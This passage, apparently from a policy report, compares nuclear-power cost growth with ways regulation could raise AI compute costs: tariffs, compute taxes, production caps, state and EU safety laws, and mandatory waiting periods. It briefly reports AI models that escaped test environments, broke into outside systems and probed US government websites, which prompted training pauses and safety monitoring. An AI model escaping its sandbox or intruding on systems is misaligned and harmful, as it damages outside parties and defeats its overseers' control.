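Here σ² measures the regulators' uncertainty about the cost of a further reduction, C″ is how quickly that cost rises as q grows, and |B″| is how quickly the benefit of a further reduction falls. A tax is better when the cost rises faster than the benefit falls, which makes Δ positive, and a limit is better when the cost rises more slowly.

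If the danger from AI grows gradually with compute, missing the target by 10% does little harm, so a tax is preferable because it avoids the risk of extreme prices. If AI becomes catastrophic above some level of compute, a limit is safer because even a small overshoot could be disastrous. In Weitzman's analysis, uncertainty about how dangerous AI is does not by itself favor either policy, because regulators who misjudge the danger would set the tax and the limit equally wrong.

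A limit on total computing capacity has another advantage for someone who wants high prices to last. When chips get cheaper to make, the savings add to the scarcity premium instead of lowering the price. Sellers keep that premium unless the government auctions the right to produce.

### Limits on production, performance and use

A production cap has to limit computing capacity rather than the number of chips. A cap on the number of chips, set when the H100 was standard, would now allow nearly four times as much computation, because Nvidia's chips have become that much faster on average. Even a yearly cap on the computing capacity produced would let the total stock of compute grow until companies retired old chips as fast as they bought new ones.

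*Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips* (Burns, 2024) suggests limiting how densely manufacturers pack transistors, in the hope of saving energy and opening the industry to new companies. Burns also expects costs to fall. Huawei's experience suggests the opposite, since its less dense chips need more silicon and electricity for the same work. Burns also notes that denser chips brought large gains in energy efficiency, which doubled about every 2.3 years between 2008 and 2023. Unlike a one-time tax, a limit on density would probably slow the fall in the cost of compute, but it would not stop it entirely, because designers could still improve memory, networking and the layout of chips.

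Limits on the speed of each chip are easier to get around. Companies can connect many slower chips, as Huawei does, although they pay more for networking and electricity.

Other proposals limit how companies use chips. The essay *Keep the Future Human* argues against building AI that matches or surpasses people. Its section *How to not build AGI* proposes capping the computation behind any model's output at 10^27 operations in total, and at 10^20 operations per second while the model runs. At full speed, 100,000 H100s would reach the first cap in about two months, and about 50,000 would reach the second. Developers would have to register and report computation at levels far below these caps. Chips could help enforce the caps by confirming their location, connecting only to approved chips, or shutting down if their license isn't renewed.

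These rules would stop the largest projects without necessarily making compute more expensive for anyone else. They could make it cheaper if the biggest buyers needed fewer chips. The essay acknowledges that the caps would become harder to maintain as hardware improves. At the October rental price of $2.74 an hour, 10^27 operations on H100s running at full speed would cost about $380 million. If rents fell as fast as hardware costs, the same computation would cost about $52 million in five years, and many more organizations could afford to break the limit.

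### Whether consumer devices could be left alone

Supporters of chip limits argue that people could still buy ordinary computers freely. Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialized chips, and a gaming graphics card is a poor substitute. According to the essay, only a few large companies would face requirements. The January tariff shows that a law can distinguish AI chips from laptop chips by speed and memory bandwidth.

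Critics reply that both kinds of chip do much the same mathematics, so any boundary is arbitrary. Manufacturers would design chips that fall just below it, and regulators would respond by covering more products. Many laws rely on arbitrary boundaries, so arbitrariness alone is not a decisive objection. But boundaries can move, and the administration considered extending the tariff to laptops and game consoles only seven months after it took effect, though the aim was to promote American manufacturing rather than to limit AI.

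A fixed threshold would also eventually cover home computers. Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000 today. If price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, the same speed will cost about $5,400 in five years and $740 in ten. Regulators would then have to either raise the threshold, which would let everyone buy more powerful hardware, or regulate personal devices. Some advocates would leave consumer chips alone unless production roughly doubled, and would then cap production or require designs unsuitable for training AI. Opponents fear that such designs would let a government or manufacturer control what people do with their own computers.

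AI chips and consumer devices compete for memory, so a limit on AI chips alone might make consumer devices cheaper in the short run. A limit on everything a chip factory produces would make them more expensive.

### Who would run these policies

| Policy | Where it applies | Who would administer it | Which countries would have to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import tariff | The border | Customs officials | None, but companies could put chips in data centers abroad |
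| Tax on chip sales | Chip designers such as Nvidia | Tax officials | Countries with competing designers |
| Data center tax | Buildings, equipment or electricity | State or federal tax officials | Countries where companies might build instead |
| Token tax | Sales of AI services | Tax officials | Few, if sellers owe tax wherever their customers live |
| Production cap | Chip and memory factories | Inspectors with access to factory records | Taiwan and South Korea, and eventually China |
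| Limits on use | Large data centers and the chips in them | An AI regulator | At least the United States and China |

A tariff is the simplest to collect, because customs officials already inspect imports. Exemptions make collection harder, since officials have to check that chips end up where the importer promised. A token tax would be hard to collect from people who run open-weight models on their own hardware, because they don't buy tokens.

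High tax rates would strain any of these systems. At 634%, the tax on a $40,000 chip would be about $254,000, so a smuggler who avoided it could charge far more than the chip cost to make and still undercut legal sellers. Data centers are easier to find than chips, but a company can build its next one in a country without the tax.

A production cap would involve the fewest companies but require the most cooperation from foreign governments. Taiwan and South Korea would have to restrict some of their most valuable exports, and they might refuse unless they received part of the scarcity premium. China could stay out at first without undermining the cap much, since Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's. But high prices elsewhere would give Chinese manufacturers a strong reason to expand.

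## Safety laws, testing and delay for frontier AI developers

AI safety laws apply to the companies that train the most capable models, whereas taxes and production limits apply to chips. The safety laws are more like nuclear regulation, because they require documents, tests and outside inspection, and some proposals would let officials stop work. Nuclear rules probably cost the most when they changed during construction and delayed the plant. Delays may also cost AI developers much more than paperwork does.

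### What the laws require

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York and California laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law. The EU's AI Act covers many kinds of AI, but its strictest rules for developers apply to the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | Enforceable from | Main duties for frontier developers |
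|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure |

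California and New York do not require developers to get approval before they train or release a model. The European Commission has more power. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

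### What compliance costs

Few estimates exist of what these duties cost. The economist Will Rinehart estimated that a company could need up to 1,140 hours to comply with one reporting rule for AI developers, which the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. At an assumed $300 an hour, that is about $340,000, so thirty such rules would cost about $10 million.

That would be a serious burden for a small company, but in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. $10 million is 0.025% of that. Even if compliance took 200 specialists who cost $1 million each, the bill would be 0.5% of compute spending. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about what Anthropic spent on compute every 13 minutes.

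Safety measures that use chips cost far more than paperwork. OpenAI said in August that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computation it needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that applied to all of a developer's work, useful computation that costs $100 today would cost $120. Chips that improve by 49% a year would cancel the increase in about five and a half months. OpenAI announced the monitoring after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The incident also led the company to pause frontier training, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. A law could require such monitoring.

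Safety work also takes skilled people away from other projects. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. That may slow the next model, but it doesn't change the price of an hour on a chip.

### Whether the rules could become a ratchet

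Nuclear regulators kept adding rules and seldom removed any, whereas AI rules have been both added and removed. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, President Biden's 2023 executive order set the first compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a developer has extra duties. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53.

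*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) describes later federal efforts to prevent or weaken regulation. A December 2025 order was meant to override state AI laws. A June 2026 order set up voluntary testing by the government and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. That same month, two members of Congress from opposing parties drafted a bill to override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

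State rules seem to be getting steadily stricter. New York allows less time for reporting incidents than California does, and Illinois has added audits. Democrats won control of the House in November, and their leader had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Some federal proposals would both loosen and tighten rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state laws but also give the federal government power to stop a release.

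Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, doubts that any government could restrain AI development for long, because doctors, farmers, software developers and many others benefit from better AI and would object. American nuclear rules loosened once demand for reactors returned. But accidents had made those rules stricter before, and AI companies have had incidents too. In the summer of 2026, models from several of them escaped their test environments and in some cases broke into outside systems.

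Compute thresholds will apply to more developers as computation gets cheaper, even without new legislation. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 pose systemic risk. At October's H100 rental price, those amounts of computation would cost about $38 million and $3.8 million, respectively. California reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which limits the effect of cheaper computation.

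The same thresholds can also become looser in practice. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. They would rather apply the rules to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or compute. Regulators can update a compute threshold, but they would have to keep deciding what counts toward it, such as whether to include the computation a developer uses to generate training data.

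Reporting duties would probably not make compute much more expensive, even if regulators kept adding them. To raise costs as nuclear regulators did, officials would need the power to stop a project or change its requirements after a company had committed money to it.

### Proposals to slow developers down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such powers in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five parts, which Parekh summarizes. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

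- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outside testers would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
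- Regulators could block a model if its safety and security had not kept up with its abilities.

Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic itself has adopted only 14 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure to keep up with competitors. Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

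Unlike the waiting period, a power to block training might have no fixed end. A regulator could hold a model until its developer met a safety standard, then raise the standard while the developer was still trying to meet it. This is the part of the plan most like nuclear licensing. Amodei also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so states could add stricter rules.

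Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, made a different proposal on the same day. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggest measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that companies could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes models capable. The proposal sets no waiting time, so the delay would depend on how long the safeguards took.

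The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes furthest. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. Like a cap on training computation, it could make compute cheaper for other buyers.

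### How waiting becomes a cost

AI chips lose value even when nobody uses them, because better ones keep coming out. Suppose a developer buys a $10 billion cluster and writes off the cost evenly over five years, or $2 billion a year. If a regulator blocks training for 90 days and the chips sit idle, the developer loses about $0.5 billion ($2 billion × 90 ÷ 365).

The true loss may be larger if the chips are new, because the delay prevents their use in the months when they are worth the most. When the cost of computation falls by a third each year, the price of replacing a $10 billion cluster drops by about $0.9 billion in the first 90 days, though it would drop by that much without the delay too.

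Few developers would leave the chips idle, though, because they could use them to serve customers, run experiments, train smaller models or do safety research. The table shows how much less the developer loses if this other work is worth 80% as much as the blocked training.

| Length of delay | Loss if the chips are idle | Loss if other work is worth 80% as much |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $77 million | $15 million |
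| Six weeks | $230 million | $46 million |
| 60 days | $329 million | $66 million |
| 90 days | $493 million | $99 million |

The 80% is an assumption, and the real figure would depend on the market. In 2026, with customers short of compute, a developer could probably have found good uses for its chips quickly. Doing so would be harder if regulators blocked every large developer at once, or if demand was weak.

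Leaving the cluster idle once for 90 days would raise the cost of its useful computation over five years by about 5%. If the chips were idle for 90 days every year, they would work for 275 days instead of 365, and each day's work would cost 33% more. At the current rate of improvement, better chips would offset that increase in under nine months. Regulators would have to keep lengthening the delay for the cost to keep rising.

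Amodei's waiting period would restrict what a developer may do with a finished model, but it would not force any chips to sit idle. Under Anthropic's own version, safety and security teams can use the new model immediately, and other researchers can keep using older models.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much a mandatory waiting period for new models would delay superintelligence. They used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were small because researchers kept working with the best AI model already in use, which was only slightly behind the new one. The exact numbers depend on uncertain assumptions about the pace of AI research, but if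 they are roughly right, a waiting period could slow AI by months while hardly changing the cost of compute.

Developers may care more about lost sales and falling behind than about idle chips. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that covered all of them would remove much of that disadvantage, though not against Chinese developers. Investors didn't seem alarmed by Anthropic's delay. Parekh reports that the company's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement, but Amodei announced many other things in the same essay.

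### Changing the rules during a training run

When a regulator ordered a backfit at a nuclear plant, crews might have to tear out finished pipes and concrete. If an AI developer's training run breaks a new rule, the developer loses only some of the computation and keeps its chips and building.

Developers also save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that training runs routinely fail partway through and restart from an earlier checkpoint. Suppose a developer is 60 days into a run on the $10 billion cluster when a new rule bans some of the data it has been using since day 30. It can return to the day 30 checkpoint and repeat the last 30 days without that data. Repeating them would cost about $164 million in chip value, or 1.6% of the cluster's price. Starting over would cost twice as much. Some rules would not require repeating any of the run,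 because developers can alter a finished model's behavior with further training.

OpenAI's experience suggests how long such an interruption might last. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company paused training of its latest models in September after its agents behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. About four weeks later, Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training had restarted. But OpenAI set its own conditions for resuming, and a regulator might have taken longer to be satisfied. The company expects to pause again as new problems appear.

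Rules about physical security would be closer to nuclear backfits. Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. If a government required every developer to separate its networks or replace insecure equipment, developers might have to rebuild parts of working data centers. But they could probably move much of their computing to other sites during the work, which a utility with one unfinished reactor could not do.

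### Supporters' aims and critics' objections

These proposals are mostly meant to improve safety and allow more time, not to make compute more expensive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* likewise supports building smarter AI while limiting how far it can surpass people.

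Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, a policy closer to rationing compute, but prefers to block models that lack adequate safeguards because that rewards companies for making them safer. A developer whose model is blocked can end the delay by improving its safeguards, but it would owe a compute tax however safe its models were.

Some people who worry about AI think these measures are much too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near a cliff, and thinks a 14-day wait is like slowing slightly when the driver needs to stop. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports growing criticism of Anthropic from AI safety advocates.

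Other critics suspect that the large companies want rules that would protect them from competition. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic already does some of what the plan would require (Terry, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026), so it would have less to change than a competitor that does none of it. A large company can also keep selling its older models while a new one waits for approval, but a startup with a single model may run out of money.

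In other ways, the plan would protect Anthropic less. It exempts companies far from the frontier, and New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The waiting period would mainly delay whichever company had just built the most capable model, giving its competitors time to catch up.

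## Which causes of nuclear cost growth carry over to AI compute

American reactors became several times more expensive because of a combination of regulation, varied designs, disappearing suppliers, weak demand and customers who had to pay whatever a plant cost. Some of these causes have close equivalents in AI compute, and others have almost none.

| Cause | How it worked in American nuclear power | Nearest equivalent in AI compute | Could regulation produce it? |
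|---|---|---|---|
| Rules changed during construction | Builders tore out finished work while interest built up | New rules for half-built data centers, models in training or chips in use | Yes, but most projects finish too quickly to meet many changes |
| Loss of standardization | Dozens of utilities built plants that differed in detail | Separate chip designs for different countries | Partly, if large markets set incompatible rules |
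| Decay of suppliers and skills | Factories and crews left the industry during a long halt | Chipmakers stop building factories and engineers leave | Only through a deep and lasting fall in orders |
| Falling demand | Growth in electricity use slowed and orders collapsed | Customers use less AI, or models that need less compute | Partly, through limits on use |
| Buyers able to pass costs on | Utilities charged their costs to captive customers | Developers raise prices, or a government covers their costs | Yes, through contracts or utility-style regulation |

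### Construction sites and factories

Eash-Gates and colleagues conclude that American nuclear costs exceeded forecasts largely because plant designs were poorly suited to the conditions at each building site. Chip factories avoid this problem by repeating the same steps millions of times, and buyers can install the chips almost anywhere. A buyer could get more than 400,000 Nvidia B300 chips for about the cost of one Vogtle reactor.

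Products that come in small units tend to get cheaper faster. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, compared energy technologies and found that unit size accounts for about a third of the variation in how much their costs fell with experience. The outliers, whose costs rose instead, were nuclear power and the equipment that removes sulfur from power plants' smoke. Governments regulate both heavily, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of regulation.

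*Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), a review of published learning rates, finds that two other traits matter, how complex a design is and how much each customer needs it altered. The essay *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?* suggests that complexity slows improvement because parts affect one another. Engineers who improve one part of a reactor, for example, have to check the rest. But a complicated manufacturing process helps, because engineers soon run out of things to optimize in a simple one. Advanced chips are also complex, with tens of billions of transistors, but engineers work out each design once and the factory then copies it.

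Nuclear companies are trying to get the same advantage by designing small reactors that factories can build. The forecasts that Eash-Gates and colleagues collected put nuclear learning rates between 1% and 10%, with small reactors at the top of the range. Irwin and Klenow (1994) measured an average learning rate of 20% for seven generations of memory chips sold between 1974 and 1992.

Chip factories are the part of the chip industry most like reactors. A new one costs about $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024), and crews build it on site. Delays and changing rules could raise its cost much as they did for nuclear plants, but this would add little to the cost of each chip. If a factory's cost doubled and it made 5.9 million AI chips over its life, as many as Nvidia will make in 2026, each chip would cost about $3,400 more, which is less than a tenth of the B300's price. Chipmakers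 can also choose which country to build in.

Construction accounts for 60–80% of the cost of nuclear electricity, according to Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel. Buildings and cooling make up only 16% of the yearly cost of AI compute, so even an increase in building costs as large as nuclear's would raise the total cost much less.

### Rules that change partway through

The rules changed many times during reactor construction partly because reactors took so long to build, 7.4 years on average in developed countries. If a regulator made an important change every two years, a 7.4-year project would face three or four changes. A data center that takes 15 months to build would have about a 60% chance of facing one, and a three-month training run would have about a one-in-eight chance. The regulator would have to change the rules about every four months to interrupt the data center as often as the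 reactor.

Short product cycles also make new requirements easier to meet. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year or two, so its engineers can design a required feature into the next one.

The closest equivalent to a nuclear backfit would be a rule that applied to chips already in use. If a government required a security feature that existing chips lacked, owners might have to replace them early. That could be very expensive, since servers and networking make up most of the cost of compute. Owners would lobby for an exemption for existing hardware, but a regulator worried about a specific danger might refuse.

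Officials may have personal reasons to keep tightening rules. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that regulators are blamed when something they approve goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well. The paper expresses uncertainty about whether an AI regulator would be in the same position. Its claim that safety oversight made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive goes well beyond what the cost studies can support, but the argument about blame doesn't depend on that claim.

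### Whether national rules could split chip designs

French and American data suggest that a company saves about 8% each time it doubles its experience with one reactor model. American utilities lost much of that saving because they built so many variants. AI chips are far more uniform, since Nvidia sells the same few designs to most of the world.

Chip designs could stay uniform even if countries set different rules. If one country required chips to report their location and another required them to keep tamper-proof logs, Nvidia could put both features in every chip and switch off whichever a customer didn't need. It would need separate designs only if the rules conflicted, for example if the United States required location reporting and China banned any chip with the hardware for it. If every large market required the same security feature, the design would stay uniform, however expensive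 it was.

Irwin and Klenow's results give a rough idea of the cost of a split. If a manufacturer divided its production equally between two versions, and nothing it learned from making one helped with the other, it would have half as much experience with each. At a learning rate of 20%, each version would then cost 25% more than a single design (1 ÷ 0.80).

In practice, much of the experience would carry over. Irwin and Klenow found that a chipmaker learns three times as much from making a chip as from a rival making one. If the company learned a third as much about one version from making the other, its effective experience with each version would be two-thirds of what it was before the split (½ + ⅓ × ½).

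| Equal versions | Extra cost if no experience carries over | Extra cost if a third carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 14% |
| 4 | 56% | 25% |

Even the 14% is probably too high, because two versions of one company's chip, unlike rivals' chips, would share a production line and most of their circuits.

Designing a separate version would also add to the price. If the design cost an extra $1 billion and the version sold a million units, that would add $1,000 to each, or 2.5% of the B300's price. If it sold only 20,000, that would add $50,000 to each. Small countries with unusual rules would therefore face very high prices, or Nvidia might not sell to them at all, which would give them a strong reason to copy a larger country's rules.

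A split like this would raise costs once. They would keep rising only if governments kept dividing the market into smaller pieces.

Separate supply chains would do more damage than separate features. Irwin and Klenow found that chipmakers learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. *Industrial policy in the global semiconductor sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) also finds large flows of knowledge between countries, probably through chip designers and equipment suppliers that work with factories in several of them. Companies can choose to cut off those flows, and governments can force them to. The closest test is China's chip industry. Huawei's chips offer much less peak speed per dollar than Nvidia's, but the gap reflects both Huawei's smaller scale and what export controls withheld from it. Chinese buyers also pay most of the resulting extra cost, while Nvidia's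 other customers still benefit from a very large market.

### What it would take for chipmakers to lose their skills

Nuclear suppliers lost their skills because they had no other customers for reactor parts, whereas chipmakers have many customers outside AI. Bown and Wang list microwaves, toasters, phones, cars, communications networks and advanced weapons among the products that need chips. If AI companies stopped buying, TSMC would still make processors for phones and laptops, and Samsung and SK Hynix would still make ordinary memory. The skills most at risk are those needed far more for AI chips than for other products, such as stacking high-bandwidth memory.

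Chipmakers would probably stop building new factories long before they closed old ones. How far orders would have to fall is uncertain. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company is considering a $20 billion factory that would earn $6 billion a year after running costs, or $30 billion over five years.

- If orders fell by a third for all five years, and earnings fell in proportion, the factory would earn $20 billion. After interest, that would be a loss, so the company wouldn't build.
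- If orders fell by 90% for one year and then recovered, it would still earn $24.6 billion, and the company might well go ahead.

A moderate fall that companies expect to last is therefore more harmful than a collapse they expect to end soon. Regulation could cause such a fall only if AI chips made up enough of the factory's orders. If AI chips were a fifth of orders, even a complete ban would leave the other four-fifths.

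ASML would feel the effects sooner than its customers because it sells machines mainly to chipmakers that are expanding or upgrading. Its orders could collapse while TSMC's existing factories were still busy. Its engineers and specialized suppliers might then move to other work, and rebuilding that network could take years.

The evidence from memory chips is mixed on how much knowledge a pause would destroy. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of chips helped little with the next, with a marginally significant effect in only two of the seven generations they studied. If that holds for AI chips, a company that skipped a generation would lose little, because it would have had to relearn most things anyway. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found pervasive learning between generations of another type of memory chip. If AI chips are more like those,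 skipping a generation would leave a company well behind. Both studies concern products much simpler than today's AI chips.

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that costs fall because engineers deliberately work to raise the share of usable chips, not simply because production grows, and that some knowledge is lost when a company moves a new process to another site. A chipmaker could therefore preserve much of its ability through a slump by keeping its engineers and its development factory, even if it made far fewer chips. Reactor builders couldn't do this as easily, because their crews had nothing to practice on between projects.

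A collapse in AI orders would at first help other industries by making memory and factory space cheaper. Later, those industries would have to pay for new factories without AI companies' help. Phones, cars and weapons would probably improve more slowly, and their makers would join AI companies in opposing the policy.

### Demand and substitutes

Reactors competed with coal plants that produced the same electricity. When nuclear costs rose and demand growth slowed, utilities could cancel their reactors and still supply enough electricity. Suppliers then lost their orders, which made the next reactor more expensive.

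AI compute is less likely to enter that spiral. For customers who need the most capable model, the only substitute that uses no compute is paying people to do the work. For easier tasks, customers can switch to a cheaper model. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) suggests that open models a little behind the frontier may be good enough for most business uses. Higher compute prices could push more customers toward them. That would hurt frontier developers, but the cheaper models also run on AI chips, so chipmakers would keep many of their orders.

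Governments could reduce demand for compute directly by banning some uses of AI or making developers liable for harm. These measures would tend to make compute cheaper in the short run, because fewer buyers would compete for the same chips. They could raise its cost only later, if chipmakers lost enough business to slow their investment.

Foreign compute is another substitute. AI Frontiers argues that AI has no input that governments can control as they control enriched uranium, because the dominance of a few chip companies is temporary. That dominance could still last many years, given how few chips Huawei can make. But a country that raised its own compute costs would face foreign competition immediately, because its companies could rent chips in a neighboring country far more easily than a utility could import electricity from a reactor in South Korea.

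### Who pays the higher cost

State regulators let American utilities earn a return on whatever they prudently invested. If the allowed return was 10%, a utility earned $100 million a year on a $1 billion plant and $200 million if the plant cost twice as much. Costs could therefore rise a long way before a utility had to stop building.

That guarantee also made it possible to finance the plants. Lockwood quotes Jens Weibezahn of Copenhagen Business School, who points out that a half-built reactor is nearly worthless to a lender if the builder defaults. AI chips are better collateral because a lender can rent or sell them to someone else, although they lose value quickly.

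AI developers have no captive customers. They could probably charge more if a rule raised costs for all of them, but if it affected only some, the others would undercut those developers, as the price war between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests. A government could recreate the utilities' position by treating AI as a public utility or by paying a developer its costs plus a fixed percentage. The developer would then have less reason to resist expensive rules, but the higher costs might not slow it down because it would be protected from them.

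Drug development shows that an industry can keep growing while its costs rise for decades. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years, a trend called Eroom's law (Moore's law spelled backward). Suggested causes include stricter regulators and the need for new drugs to improve on good, cheap older ones. Companies kept spending because patents let them charge high prices for successful drugs, and insurers and governments pay. The rising cost was for finding and testing each new drug, not for making more pills. The best comparison is therefore with the cost of developing a frontier model and getting it approved, which could rise even while compute got cheaper.

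### Taking the comparison literally

Opponents of AI regulation sometimes warn that regulation could do to AI what it did to nuclear power. In an online debate, one participant with experience in the energy industry called this comparison misleading. Another replied that the usual claim is only about history, and that overregulation played a huge part in making reactors uncompetitive. The first agreed that rule changes during construction could have been a significant obstacle, then described what would happen if AI literally followed the same path. Governments would keep changing the rules, and developers would have to stop large training runs partway through. AI would never become cheaper than human workers. By the time the rules were loosened, the experts would have left and nobody would remember how to build language models at a reasonable cost.

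The participant doubted that this would happen, because an industry's past probably constrains nuclear power much more than it constrains AI or medicine. They proposed slow vaccine trials as a better example of regulation holding back progress.

The early steps of the scenario are plausible, since governments already change AI rules often and OpenAI has paused training over safety problems. But such interruptions cost AI developers far less than reactor builders. Customers already find AI worth paying for, so regulation would have to take away an existing advantage.

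The loss of expertise is the step least likely to carry over to AI compute. A welder's skill is lost when the welder retires, but anyone can copy an open-weight model, and companies such as DeepSeek publish many of their methods. A long ban could still scatter the small teams that know how to run the largest training clusters. Their successors would have to relearn that work, but could start from the published models and methods.

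## How large the cost increase would have to be, and how long it could last

If chipmakers and developers keep their skills, AI compute will continue to get cheaper after a regulation raises its cost. The delay lasts until the normal fall in cost cancels the increase.

### Calculating the delay

Suppose a policy multiplies the cost of compute by k, once, and the cost then falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it is k ÷ g^t times what it was before the policy. It is back where it started when g^t equals k, so the delay in years is

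D = ln k ÷ ln g

Epoch AI's hardware trend of 49% a year gives g = 1.49. Doubling the cost of compute then causes a delay of 0.693 ÷ 0.399, or 1.7 years, and a tenfold increase causes one of 5.8 years. The cost of a given AI ability falls faster than the cost of hardware, so the same increase delays access to that ability for less time.

| What gets cheaper | Yearly factor g | Delay from a doubling | From a tenfold rise | From a hundredfold rise |
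|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation, trend since the early 2010s | 1.32 | 2.5 years | 8.3 years | 16.6 years |
| Computation, 2023–25 | 1.49 | 1.7 years | 5.8 years | 11.5 years |
| Running a model with a given test score | 5 | 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| Training a model with a given level of ability | 15 | 3 months | 10 months | 1.7 years |

The third row uses the low end of the range in *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues. The last row multiplies the 49% hardware trend by the gain from better methods and data. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* gives a best guess that these cut the computation needed for a given ability tenfold each year. The guess is very uncertain, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times, so the combined trend could cancel a tenfold cost increase in anywhere from about six months to two years.

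*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even faster estimate, a yearly fall of 16- to 60-fold for abilities that an earlier model has already reached. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supports preparing to restrain AI. A commenter objects that a few models, such as Grok 3, drive this result because they used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability.

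Because the delay depends on the logarithm of k, each additional year requires a much larger cost increase. At the 49% rate, a five-year delay requires a 7-fold increase and a ten-year delay requires a 54-fold increase. If something gets five times cheaper each year, a government would have to raise its cost 3,125-fold to delay it by five years.

Even doubling the yearly cost of compute would require a drastic policy. Servers and networking make up 73% of that cost, so a tax on them alone would have to be 137% to double the total.

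The formula assumes that everyone pays the increase, that it stays in force, and that technical progress continues at the same speed. It gives only the time until a fixed amount of compute is as affordable as before. Frontier developers buy more compute each year, so their delay is different. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a developer's compute grows at that rate and it keeps to its planned dollar budget, doubling the price puts it seven months behind schedule (ln 2 ÷ ln 3.3 ≈ 0.58 years), and a tenfold rise puts it 1.9 years behind. It stays that far behind as long as the higher price lasts.

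### Whether expensive compute would slow better methods

Algorithmic progress might not continue at the same speed. Expensive compute gives researchers a reason to look for methods that use less of it, but they also need compute to test their ideas.

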